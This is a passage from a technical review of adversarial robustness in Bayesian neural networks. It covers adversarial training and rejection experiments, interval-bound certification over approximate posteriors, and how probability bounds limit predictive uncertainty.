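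Arce and colleagues also tested rejection on a mix of digit and clothing images. They attacked the digits to raise their entropy and change their predicted labels, attacked the clothing to lower its entropy, and then discarded the more uncertain half of the images. The mixture and learned-attacker defences had higher accuracy on the remaining images than the reactive defences at every attack strength. More accurate classification of the digits could explain much of their advantage over an undefended network. If all the clothing were discarded, the undefended network would still have only 53% accuracy on digits attacked at a limit of 2, compared with 87% for the mixture defence. Reporting the share of clothing among the images kept would separate the effect of better classification from that of better rejection.

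Uncertainty improved most clearly in a regression task, predicting wine quality. For Gaussian predictions with a constant variance, the lowest possible NLL is 1.42 plus the logarithm of the root-mean-square error. With the learned-attacker defence, the error under PGD was 0.90, which gives a minimum NLL of 1.31. The measured NLL was 1.34, so the network's predicted uncertainty roughly matched its errors. For the undefended network, the minimum was 4.1 and the measured value was 149. The match was looser on a second dataset, on building energy efficiency, with a minimum of 2.7 and a measured NLL of 3.5.

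All of these networks used mean-field inference, so the experiments can't show whether adversarial training would improve the uncertainty of HMC or FSVI more or less than that of mean-field inference.

### Bounding the averaged prediction

Interval bounds apply to one weight setting at a time. If a network always predicts with the same 100 stored weight samples, averaging each sample's lower bound on the correct class's probability gives a valid lower bound for the network's prediction. This works for HMC, which produces a fixed set of samples, but not for a variational network that draws new weights for every prediction, because a bound for one set of draws doesn't cover the next.

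*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) propagates ranges of weights as well as inputs to cover the whole approximate posterior, q. Suppose a box of weight settings has probability 0.95 under q, and every setting in it gives the correct class a probability between l and u for every permitted input. The posterior predictive probability of that class then lies between 0.95l and 0.95u + 0.05, since settings outside the box could give it any probability from 0 to 1.

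For example, a classifier might have one weight, w, and log-odds wx. If w is between 1.8 and 2.2 inside the box and x is between 0.9 and 1.1, the log-odds lie between 1.62 and 2.42, and the probability lies between 0.835 and 0.918. Allowing for weights outside the box widens the probability range to between 0.79 and 0.92, so no attack within the limit can change the label.

The box is the main difficulty in a large network. With independent Gaussians on 100,000 weights, a box that holds 90% of the probability must extend about 4.9 standard deviations on each side of every mean. A box that extends only three holds practically none, because some weight almost always falls outside it. Wide boxes give loose bounds, which get looser with every layer. Using many boxes helps, but in so many dimensions each narrow box holds almost no probability.

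The choice of inference method can make these bounds misleading. Mean-field inference is convenient because the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, but it tends to understate the spread of the weights. In the earlier two-weight example, a range of two standard deviations is ±0.87 for each weight under the mean-field fit but ±2 under the true posterior. An overconfident approximation can therefore be easier to certify. The certificate is valid for the network that uses q, but it does not show how well q represents the posterior.

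Bounds of this kind also do not account for disagreement between weight samples. In the earlier example, the classifier has 100 pixels that are black in every training image. Under the exact posterior, brightening those pixels by up to 0.3 cannot push the averaged probability of the correct class below about 0.87. But each weight sample has its own worst image, on which its log-odds fall to about −8. Averaging the samples' separate minimum probabilities gives a lower bound close to zero. No single image is the worst case for every sample, so the proof fails even though the prediction is safe.

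When a network is trained on such bounds, the robust likelihood penalises every weight setting that responds strongly to the black pixels, so training shifts the distribution of the weights on those pixels towards zero. This makes the network easier to certify, but the sampled networks' predictions then differ less when someone brightens those pixels.

### From bounds on probabilities to bounds on uncertainty

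A bound on the predicted probabilities also limits the uncertainty. In the one-weight example, the correct class has a probability between 0.79 and 0.92, so total uncertainty lies between about 0.27 and 0.51 nats, whatever the attacker does. The NLL cannot exceed −ln 0.79 ≈ 0.24. Averaging the worst-case NLL of each test input gives a guaranteed upper bound on the average NLL of the test set, and the same approach works for the Brier score.

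Preventing an attacker from getting a foreign image accepted requires a different bound. The defender must prove that no class's probability exceeds, say, 0.9 for the image or any permitted alteration of it. With two classes, this keeps total uncertainty at or above 0.325 nats. If the rejection threshold is lower than that, the system will reject all of these images. Certified accuracy, as computed by Wicker and colleagues, does not guarantee this, because it covers only whether familiar images keep their correct labels.
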